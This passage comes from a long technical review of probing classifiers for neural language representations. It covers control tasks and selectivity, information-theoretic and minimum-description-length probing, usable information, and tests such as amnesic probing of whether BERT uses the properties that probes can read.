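| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

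The large hidden layer gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Shrinking it to ten units barely reduced accuracy, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for tagging. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on this task, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably raise it. The use of dropout by Adi and colleagues is therefore less reassuring, although their tasks were different and their probes may not have memorised.

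In a second experiment, the probe had to predict which word each word depends on in the parse tree. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word one of three rules at random, so that it always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer learned these arbitrary rules slightly better than real syntax, scoring 93.0% on the control task and 92.3% on the real one. The simplest probe, which multiplies the two words' vectors together through a table of weights, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. Hewitt and Liang inferred that this simpler probe could not extract some information about syntax trees. Choosing the most selective probe can therefore miss information that is in the vectors.

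Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear probes with those of ten multilayer ones. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probes often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although its annotated tag is singular. The linear probes made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the multilayer probes detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately, then combined the two themselves. They preferred to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had done.

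### Two layers in reverse order

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first LSTM layer was better than its second for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's own trained word vectors. The results for the linear probe were:

| Vectors | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
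| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than layer 2 on accuracy but 5.4 points lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes use a word's identity to help predict its tag, and that this identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors. On accuracy alone, layer 2 was barely better than an untrained network. But the probe on layer 2 could not identify words as easily, so it probably relied more on something the network had learned.

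That is plausible, but the reversal comes entirely from the control column. The results show that layer 2 is worse for memorising words, but not whether it is better at representing parts of speech. The control task is also a harsh test of word identity, because a probe must tell apart thousands of words to learn their random tags. For real tags, it often only needs to detect that a word resembles other nouns. A probe that does badly on the control task might therefore still get many real tags from the word alone.

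The table also conflicts with the idea that only the probe can learn a control task, because control accuracy varied by more than ten points with the vectors while the probe's design stayed the same. A high control score can mean that the probe is good at memorising or that the vectors make words easy to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on the random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's criterion, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. Others used information theory to argue that reading a property and learning the task cannot be separated in the way control tasks assume.

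### Why random labels suit words better than sentences

Control tasks work because words recur. "Run" appears in both training and test sentences, so a probe that has memorised its random tag can predict that tag correctly in the test set. Whole sentences hardly ever recur. If researchers assigned each sentence a random tense, no probe could predict the labels of new sentences, and every probe would score about 50%. Selectivity would then be accuracy minus 50 points for every probe, which is no more informative than the majority baseline. Belinkov noted in the 2021 review that it was unclear how to apply control tasks to sentence-level properties, which most of the early work on sentence encoders had studied.

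One solution is to assign the random labels by another recurring property, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed states from different positions in a language model's written reasoning. Success was more common at earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The control task therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label.

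Another solution is to keep the test words out of training, as Bisazza and Tump did for French. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are then unnecessary, since a probe cannot have memorised a word it has never seen. But the probe can still learn other shortcuts, such as that an unfamiliar word ending in "-ed" is usually a past tense.

### What one word's vector contains about its neighbours

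Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that a probe could often identify a word's neighbours from that word's BERT vector alone. A probe given only one word's vector may therefore still work out grammar by comparing words, which many studies had assumed it could not do. Using a vector from BERT's third layer, a probe named the exact next word in 62.3% of cases, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. The best layer for the previous word gave 51.2%. BERT's plain word vectors, which contain nothing about the particular sentence, gave at most about 12%.

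If the vector for "run" encodes the previous word, "a", a probe can learn from its training data that "run" is a noun in that position. The probe would then have learned the grammar itself, using only the neighbouring words encoded in the vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann called this the context-only hypothesis, and argued that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in a word's vector should be able to reject it.

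In their view, none of the usual baselines can do that. Plain word vectors contain no context, and control tasks test only whether a probe can memorise individual words. An untrained encoder is the strongest baseline because it does mix in neighbouring words, but a trained encoder may outscore it simply by preserving context in a form the probe can use more easily.

Zhang and Bowman's trained encoders were worse than untrained ones at identifying neighbouring words, and the best of them were better at tagging. This had seemed to settle part of the question, but a state might record only that some article came before, not whether it was "a" or "the". A classifier would then do badly at naming the word, though the state would still be very useful for tagging. Kunz and Kuhlmann described their own test as conservative for this reason. But their hypothesis then becomes hard to distinguish from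 its rival, because an encoder that groups "a" and "the" together because they play the same role has learned some grammar.

Kunz and Kuhlmann found that immediate neighbours were easiest to identify from BERT's second and third layers, and words two or three places away from layers five and six. They pointed out that lower layers would do well on parts of speech, and middle layers on syntax, if those layers just contained the context each task needs. Researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that networks analyse language in stages.

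Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested whether a small training set guards against probes that learn the task themselves. They trained probes to classify the grammatical relation between two linked words. If BERT had stored the relation ready-made, its advantage over plain word vectors should have been largest when the probe had few examples. But with up to 1,024 examples, the plain vectors did better than BERT's best layer. Kunz and Kuhlmann thought that probes first learn simple cues such as the word "the", which is easier to recognise in a plain vector.

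This result does not necessarily contradict what Zhang and Bowman found with little data, because the experiments covered different ranges of training set size. One per cent of Zhang and Bowman's training sentences contains roughly 10,000 words, more than twice the largest training set in this experiment. They also compared against a random network, which is a weaker baseline than trained word vectors.

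### Test items that the probe has already seen

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for repetition in 17 datasets for probing words, phrases and pairs of phrases, and found a great deal in most of them. They reported that a simple memorising rule covered 97.1% of the test items in one standard part-of-speech dataset, and 62.2% for relations between linked words in the same collection. The 97.1% figure is probably the share of test words that had appeared in training, since a per-word lookup tags only about 90% of words correctly on such text.

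Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the items that the rule covered and tested the probes on the rest. On part of speech, a multilayer probe reached 84.3% on BERT and 48.8% on a BERT with random weights. They concluded that much of the apparent similarity between trained and untrained encoders came from the datasets, and that ordinary probes can distinguish the two once the repeated items are removed.

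The reported drops in accuracy imply original scores of about 97% and 83%. Removing the repeated items widened an already large gap from 14 points to 35. The much closer results that had worried people came from untrained LSTMs, which this study did not include.

The filtered test also favours trained encoders. The remaining words are mostly new to the probe, and random word vectors carry no information about which familiar words a new word resembles. Trained word vectors can carry this information, so a trained encoder can have an advantage without using the rest of the sentence. Familiar words with more than one possible tag, such as "run", would have been a better test of whether the encoders use context.

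The gap also depended heavily on the task. When the probe had to predict whether two words were linked at all, BERT scored 79.3% on one filtered dataset and a random version of BERT scored 72.7%.

### Do encoders keep their ranking?

Much of the early work compared encoders, and these objections apply less to comparisons than to single scores. If a probe's own learning adds five points to every encoder's score, the order of the encoders stays the same. Conneau and colleagues, among others, had found similar trends with linear and multilayer probes, although Belinkov called this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". This reasoning fails if the probe's own learning adds more to one encoder's score than to another's, as Hewitt and Liang suspected for the two layers of ELMo.

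In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) checked whether encoders rank similarly across different probing set-ups. They tested seven sentence encoders on nine English probing tasks, using four kinds of probe and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. They measured how strongly the encoders' scores in one set-up correlated with their scores in another.

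Logistic regression and the multilayer probe agreed most, with an average correlation of 0.79. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, had correlations of about 0.64 with both. Naive Bayes, a simple method that ignores how the numbers in a vector vary together, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.32 with the other three, so a paper that used it could have ranked the encoders quite differently. The defence holds fairly well on average for the two kinds of probe that most researchers used, but their correlation fell to 0.48 in the worst combination of training sizes.

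Some of this disagreement comes from the method. Eger and colleagues counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2, which, with seven encoders, removes any correlation weaker than about 0.55. They also reported that results were least stable with 2,000 and 100,000 training sentences, and Conneau and colleagues had used 100,000. But Eger and colleagues defined stability as agreement with the other sizes, which is bound to make the smallest and largest sizes look least stable. They recommended logistic regression with about 10,000 sentences, but warned that results in a "region of stability" are not necessarily true.

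They then used that set-up to test encoders in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. The encoders' scores in these languages mostly correlated weakly or not at all with their scores on the same task in English. A ranking of encoders that stays the same when the probe changes can therefore still hold for only one language.

### Probes on new data

The same doubts apply to probes of large language models, where the label often correlates with particular wording. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a probe sorted questions into six levels of difficulty with 90% accuracy. A classifier using only weighted word counts, with no language model, reached 73%, compared with 17% for guessing. Most of the probe's accuracy above chance could therefore be achieved from the words of the question alone. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires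 two controls, a task with random labels and the best classifier one can build from surface differences in the text.

A stricter test is to make the wording misleading, as *Structured but Silent* (2026) did with 220 requests to an AI system. The probe had to identify three features of what each request required, and it got all three right for 60% of the requests. Classifiers that used words, word sequences or sentence embeddings got all three right for 36 to 39%. The surface cues available to those classifiers cannot alone explain the difference.

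Other probes did much worse when the data changed. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) probed seven embedding models for the language level of foreign-language learners, using about 6,000 texts from nine collections in seven languages. They compared the probes with a baseline that used only text length and average sentence and word length. They measured agreement with the human ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

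The probes averaged 0.587, 0.141 above the baseline, when the training and test texts came from the same mixture of collections. When Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested on a whole collection left out of training, the average fell to 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. Multilayer probes and larger models showed the same drop.

The make-up of the collections may explain the drop. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 were at the second or third level. In one English collection, all but one of the 488 texts were at the third level or above. A probe that recognises the language or the essay topic can therefore guess the level quite well without assessing the writing. However, the texts were also rated differently across collections, and in one the rating was just the course the student was attending. Even a probe that measured general proficiency would agree somewhat less with the ratings in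 a new collection, so the drop probably exaggerates the failure.

A probe may fail on new data because of the rule it learned or because of the model's vectors. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes. They probed ten language models for whether statements were true, then altered the statements with typing errors, negation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes for each type of alteration, so the probes did not have to rely on a rule learned from the original statements.

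Probes on one Llama model began with an AUC of at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The scores fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, and they fell faster when the researchers asked the model itself whether a statement was true. Haller and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of truth is itself fragile. Heavy typing errors can destroy part of a statement's meaning, which would lower any reader's score, but that does not explain the decline for correct sentences in an unusual order.

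Probes for grammaticality seem to generalize better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using one type of construction, then tested them on others, and most still worked. Accuracy was higher when the training and test sentences used the same construction, by an average of 14% at the critical point in the sentence and 7% at its end, so the probes had learned something specific to the construction as well as something general.

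## Measuring information or ease of extraction, 2020 to 2022

Researchers used untrained encoders, control tasks and filtered test sets to correct for whatever inflates a probe's accuracy, but they kept accuracy as the measure. In 2020, several researchers asked what a probe ought to measure. People had often described probing, loosely, as finding out how much information a vector contains about tense or part of speech. Information theory defines that amount exactly, but applying the definition led to an awkward result.

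### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

The entropy of a property T measures how uncertain someone is about it before seeing any evidence:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values t, and p(t) is the probability of each. If half of all sentences are in the past tense, the entropy of tense is one bit. If 85% are, it is 0.61 bits, because a guess is usually right. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

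I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing should estimate this quantity. Nobody can compute it directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each vector. A probe supplies an approximation. Its cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, is

cross-entropy = H(T|R) + KL

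KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information.

Suppose tense has an entropy of one bit and, on plenty of new data, a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits and a multilayer probe has 0.25. The linear probe shows that the vectors contain at least 0.6 bits about tense, and the multilayer probe raises this bound to 0.75, which is closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advised researchers to use the best-performing probe they could train, however complex, which reversed the usual advice. Hewitt and Liang had distinguished between a vector that encodes structure and a probe that has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, because the two are the same if the goal is to estimate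 mutual information.

### Why a vector can match its sentence but not exceed it

The same definition lets one compare a vector with the sentence S that it came from.

1. The encoder computes R from S alone, so by the data processing inequality I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).
2. Assume that no two sentences get the same vector. Some function then turns each vector back into its sentence.
3. That function computes S from R alone, so the inequality also gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R).
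4. The two amounts are therefore equal.

Pimentel and colleagues made this argument about BERT. They considered the assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences and, rounding aside, two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector.

Later work supports the assumption for transformers that read from left to right. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that such models almost surely give different texts different final states, both before and after training. They compared about five billion pairs of texts in several models and found no pair with identical states. They also recovered the exact wording of 100 short texts from the states in one layer of GPT-2. Their method runs candidate words through the model until the resulting state matches, so it requires a copy of the model. A simple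 classifier may be unable to use information that can only be recovered this way.

Averaged word vectors violate the assumption because they ignore word order, so an average can lose, in the strict sense, information about who did what to whom. An LSTM with random weights will almost never give two sentences the same vector, so it loses almost no information. If the sentences themselves indicate tense, then by this definition almost any encoder that keeps them distinct would encode tense, trained or not. So would a list that assigns each sentence its own arbitrary number.

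### Gains over a word's identity

To give their estimates a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions, which remove information from a vector. Theirs replaced BERT's vector for a word with a fixed vector for that word, such as one from fastText, and so removed the context. The gain is the extra information in the original:

gain = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

where c is the control function. They estimated both terms with multilayer probes, training 50 for each estimate and keeping the best. They tested a multilingual BERT on 11 languages, predicting parts of speech and the grammatical relation between two linked words. These are some of the results, in bits:

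| Language and task | Entropy of the labels | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Korean, part of speech | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Turkish, part of speech | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| English, relation | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Turkish, relation | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

BERT had a positive gain on part of speech in only five of the 11 languages. It had a positive gain on relations in all 11, but never more than about 12% of the labels' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline. Dividing by the labels' entropy makes the gains look small, though. In English, fastText leaves one bit of uncertainty about the relation, and BERT removes more than half of it.

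The negative gains are a bigger problem for the theory, because the true gain can't be below zero. Removing information cannot make a vector more informative. Pimentel and colleagues explained that with limited training data, the probe on BERT was further from the true probabilities than the probe on fastText. The experiment therefore also measured how easily a probe could learn from each kind of vector. The researchers acknowledged that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and left others to define "ease of extraction".

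### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed such a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. That is 0.32 bits for a probability of 0.8, one bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to provide one.

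In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain after every block. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total code length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their vectors)

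The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

In an invented example, two encoders produce vectors for 800 sentences, each labelled as past or present tense. For both encoders, a probe trained on all 800 vectors labels 95% of new sentences correctly.

| Labels sent | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100, without a probe | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits |
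| 101–200, probe trained on 100 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits |
| 201–400, probe trained on 200 | 200 × 0.4 = 80 bits | 200 × 0.9 = 180 bits |
| 401–800, probe trained on 400 | 400 × 0.3 = 120 bits | 400 × 0.6 = 240 bits |
| Total | 350 bits | 620 bits |

The final accuracies are equal, but A has a much shorter code because its probe learned most of the rule from the first 100 sentences, while B's probe had learned nothing useful by then.

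Voita and Titov also used a second code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and more precise weights make the message longer. The two codes gave similar results.

### Real tags and random tags

Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

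| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

With plain word vectors, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, yet the random tags needed a much longer code. This is probably because nothing about a new word reveals its random tag, so the tag has to be encoded in full the first time each word appears. A new word's real tag can often be predicted from similar words. Final accuracy hardly reflects this difference, since by then the probe has seen most words. The code was shorter for the real tags in all ten probe designs, although accuracy on these vectors was higher for the random tags in eight.

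Code length also distinguished ELMo's two layers, whose accuracies were so close that their order changed with the probe's random starting weights. Layer 1 had the shorter code. Layer 2 had scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, so two corrections for the same weakness of accuracy rank the layers in opposite orders.

The comparison with untrained networks is less decisive than it may look. On a larger data set, Voita and Titov reported a part-of-speech code of 462,000 bits for ELMo's word vectors alone, 294,000 when a network with random weights processed them, and 192,000 when the trained network did. The trained network has a clear advantage, saving 270,000 bits, but the network with random weights also saved 168,000.

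Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that code length also depends on the size of the data set. Suppose Alice sends 100,000 labels in the example above, and each label after the 800th costs 0.3 bits with either encoder. The totals are then 30,110 and 30,380 bits, so the large difference between the encoders shrinks to less than 1%. Whitney and colleagues proposed fixing the target loss instead and measuring how hard it is to learn a predictor that reaches it.

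### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. They rewrote the probe's loss as

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

A probe's loss can be low because the vectors are informative or because the probe has closely fitted the true probabilities. A control task randomises the labels, while a control function randomises the vectors. Both methods subtract one loss from another in the hope of cancelling the KL terms, which measure how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that, with ideal randomisation, the two methods' remaining errors differ only by terms unrelated to the vectors.

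The proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's control task violates this assumption because it gives each word a fixed random tag, and the vector reveals the word. The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues also kept each word's identity. The equivalence therefore holds for idealised versions of the two methods.

Zhu and Rudzicz compared the two criteria across more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish. The rank correlations were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, respectively, though they described the agreement as high. Correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same control were similarly weak.

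### Accuracy against complexity

Later in 2020, some of the researchers who had recommended the most powerful probe moderated their position. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued that choosing a probe by accuracy alone reveals a property of the sentences rather than of the vectors. Choosing by simplicity alone is no better, because a very simple probe often works best when its input is only the identity of the word.

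"Pareto Probing" (2020) trained many probes of different complexity and kept those that no other probe beat on both accuracy and simplicity. Plotted together, these probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and one kind of vector is better than another if its curve is higher. The paper measured complexity by the size of a linear probe's weights, for example, or by how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels.

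In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText vectors and vectors that encoded only a word's identity gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every size of linear probe. The identity vectors had an advantage because training adjusted them along with the probe, while the other vectors stayed fixed. But Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result mainly to the task, since looking up each word's usual tag already gave 86% accuracy in English, leaving little for context to add.

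They recommended harder tasks and tried one, predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on. BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40 on a measure that summarises the whole frontier. BERT was also ahead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly behind in Marathi, where the training data contained only about 3,000 words.

### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. An encrypted message contains as much mutual information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted one, but only to a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues therefore limited the reader to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(T|R), is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can achieve,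 and the usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. In the earlier example with two numbers, a and b, no linear classifier can predict whether their signs agree better than chance, so the linearly usable information is zero. After the small ReLU layer it is one bit, even though that layer discards half a bit of the total information. V-information thus makes precise Alain and Bengio's idea of suitability for a linear classifier.

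Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) applied the theory to probes in *Conditional probing*. They concluded that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing", whereas Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing might be pointless. The choice of V is then a hypothesis about how a network stores a property.

Conditional probing also improved the comparison with a baseline. It gives one probe the baseline and the vector together, gives another the baseline alone, and subtracts the second probe's score from the first's. This helps when, for example, a vector records a word's part of speech only if it differs from the word's usual one. On its own, that vector would score worse than a plain word vector, although it contains exactly what the plain vector lacks. Adi and colleagues had done something similar in 2016 when they retrained their word-order probe without the sentence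 vector.

On detailed part-of-speech tags, the usual comparison of ELMo's layers gave 0.20 bits beyond the word vectors for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. Hewitt and Liang were right to suspect that much of the difference came from how easily a probe could identify the word. But layer 1 still came out slightly ahead, although layer 2 had scored higher on selectivity.

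Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised Pimentel's earlier analysis in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They noted that it described a probe with unlimited data, for which there is no reason to use a trained encoder. Their new measure depends on the number of examples used to train the probe. With very few examples, a probe using BERT vectors can overfit and make worse predictions than the labels' overall frequencies would. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches the usable information for that family of probes.

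### What "encodes tense" can still mean

Both sides had thus come to measure what a limited probe can learn. Of the early wordings, "encodes" is the weakest. If it is a claim about mutual information, it does not distinguish the French translation encoder of Conneau and colleagues from its untrained version. The two also differ very little in accuracy on tense.

The terms "readable" and "extractable" are still accurate if one also names the kind of probe and the amount of training data. For example, the autoencoder's low score on word content shows how little of that information a logistic regression could use with the data it had, but not how much the vectors contained.

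### Simple and complex probes since 2025

Recent studies mostly use linear probes, partly because complex ones seldom change the conclusions. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), non-linear probes were more accurate, but the models' ranking and the trend across layers stayed the same. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear and multilayer probes on word forms in six languages. The multilayer probes were rarely more selective, except sometimes in Turkish for several families of models.

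Other results show that linear probes can miss a lot. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, noted that two models can produce identical outputs from differently arranged vectors. At the last layer, under some conditions, the two sets of vectors differ only by a linear transformation and a shift, so a suitable family of probes should not depend on the arrangement. They proved that if such a family is also a finite-dimensional linear space, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case. Degree-two probes can also multiply pairs of numbers, which is enough to tell whether two signs agree. On an agreement task with three sizes of the Pythia language model, degree-two probes raised AUC by 17 to 20 points over linear probes.

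This gives researchers slightly more capacity than linear probes, without the full capacity of a multilayer network. The first layer of a multilayer probe can absorb the same transformation, so this does not show that multilayer probes depend on how the vectors are arranged. The theorem excludes multilayer probes only because they do not form a linear space.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the probing literature never resolved the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They found the same trade-off in a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The method learns a mapping between the network's state and the algorithm's variables, then swaps parts of the state between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With a sufficiently complex non-linear mapping, the outputs matched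 the algorithm's predictions perfectly even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

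## Whether a network uses what a probe can read, 2020 to 2026

Accuracy, selectivity, code length and usable information all measure what a separately trained probe can do with a network's vectors, not whether the network's own output depends on the property being probed. From 2020 on, several groups tested for this dependence by making a property useless during training, or by removing it from the vectors afterwards and checking what changed.

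### How an unused property can be readable

Suppose a network judges hotel reviews from a vector of two numbers. The first is positive for favourable reviews and negative for complaints, and the output layer uses only this number. The second is higher for reviews in the past tense, a difference that remains from the word vectors only because nothing in training removed it. A probe can read tense from the second number, but setting it to zero in every review would not change any of the network's judgments.

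A property can also be readable because it correlates with something the network needs. Suppose 80 of 100 complaints are long, but only 20 of 100 favourable reviews are. A length probe given only the first number in the encoding, which separates complaints from favourable reviews, can predict "long" for every complaint and "short" for every favourable review. It is right on 160 of the 200 reviews, or 80%, compared with a majority baseline of 50%, even though the network never computed length.

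A removal test can also mislead. The length probe actually reads the opinion, so removing what it reads would ruin the network's judgments. An experimenter who thought the probe read length would wrongly conclude that the network uses length.

### Training on sentences with only one tense

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained encoders on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense cannot help a network classify these pairs, because it is always the same. The researchers built two more training sets similarly, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same encoders on ordinary samples of equal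 size.

One encoder added up the word vectors of a sentence. The other three were BiLSTMs that used the last state, the average of all states, or each unit's largest value. All four started from GloVe vectors, which training could adjust. Ravichander and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained probes with one hidden layer of 200 units. The probing tasks followed those of Conneau and colleagues, with the same safeguard against memorised words. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy in per cent, first after ordinary training of the encoder and then after training it with the property held constant. The majority baseline is 50%.

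| Encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| BiLSTM, largest values | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Making the property useless for the task never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. A probe's success at detecting tense in an encoder trained for inference is therefore no evidence that the encoder needs tense to judge inference.

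Much of the tense information came from the word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% for the summed vectors, and from 82.5% to 61.4% for the averaging BiLSTM. When they then repeated the main experiment with random word vectors, tense scores were between 61 and 64% with either kind of training data, and subject number scores were between 67 and 71%.

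Those scores are still above 50%, but a probe could reach them even if the encoder had learned nothing about grammar. "Was" and "were" have different vectors even when the vectors are random, so a probe can learn which of the two goes with plural subjects. The comparison did not include an untrained encoder with random word vectors, which would have shown whether inference training added anything.

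The property was also not perfectly constant. The rules that picked out past-tense sentences agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included. And training a network almost entirely on past-tense main verbs doesn't push it to discard tense, even though it doesn't need tense for the task.

Ravichander and colleagues addressed both problems with an artificial task. The "sentences" were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and one string followed from another if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so the *c* varied but was irrelevant to the task. Probes still predicted from the encoder's vector whether a string contained a *c*, with accuracy well above chance.

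Ravichander and colleagues varied the encoder's size from 10 to 600 units. The smaller encoders did the main task just as well, but the *c* was harder to read from them. An encoder with little capacity may discard information the task doesn't require. Since this task depends only on first letters, even a modest network had spare capacity, so it was probably more likely to keep irrelevant information than it would be on a demanding task.

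### Erasing a property from BERT

Ravichander and colleagues showed that an encoder can contain a property it had no use for. To find out whether a given network uses a given property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows when the property has two values:

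1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights form a vector **w**.
2. Subtract from each vector **h** its component in the direction of **w**, which gives

**h**′ = **h** − (**w**·**h** / **w**·**w**) **w**

3. Now **w**·**h**′ is zero for every vector, so this probe gives the same answer for all of them.
4. Train a new linear probe on the altered vectors and remove its direction too. Stop when a new probe does no more than about one point better than always guessing the commonest label.

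In the first section's invented example, a probe with weights 1, −1 and 0 could tell the tense of four sentences. The vector for "She walks home" is 0.2, 0.5, 0.7. Its weighted sum is −0.3 and **w**·**w** is 2, so removing the probe's direction gives 0.35, 0.35, 0.7. The vector for "He closed the door" changes from 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 to 0.35, 0.35, 0.6. The first two numbers are now equal, and no linear probe can get all four sentences right. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, and clearing a property from them took between 7 and 22 rounds. With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

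Any change to the vectors may worsen BERT's predictions, whatever it removes, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of directions at random as a control. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, in percentages except for the number of directions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
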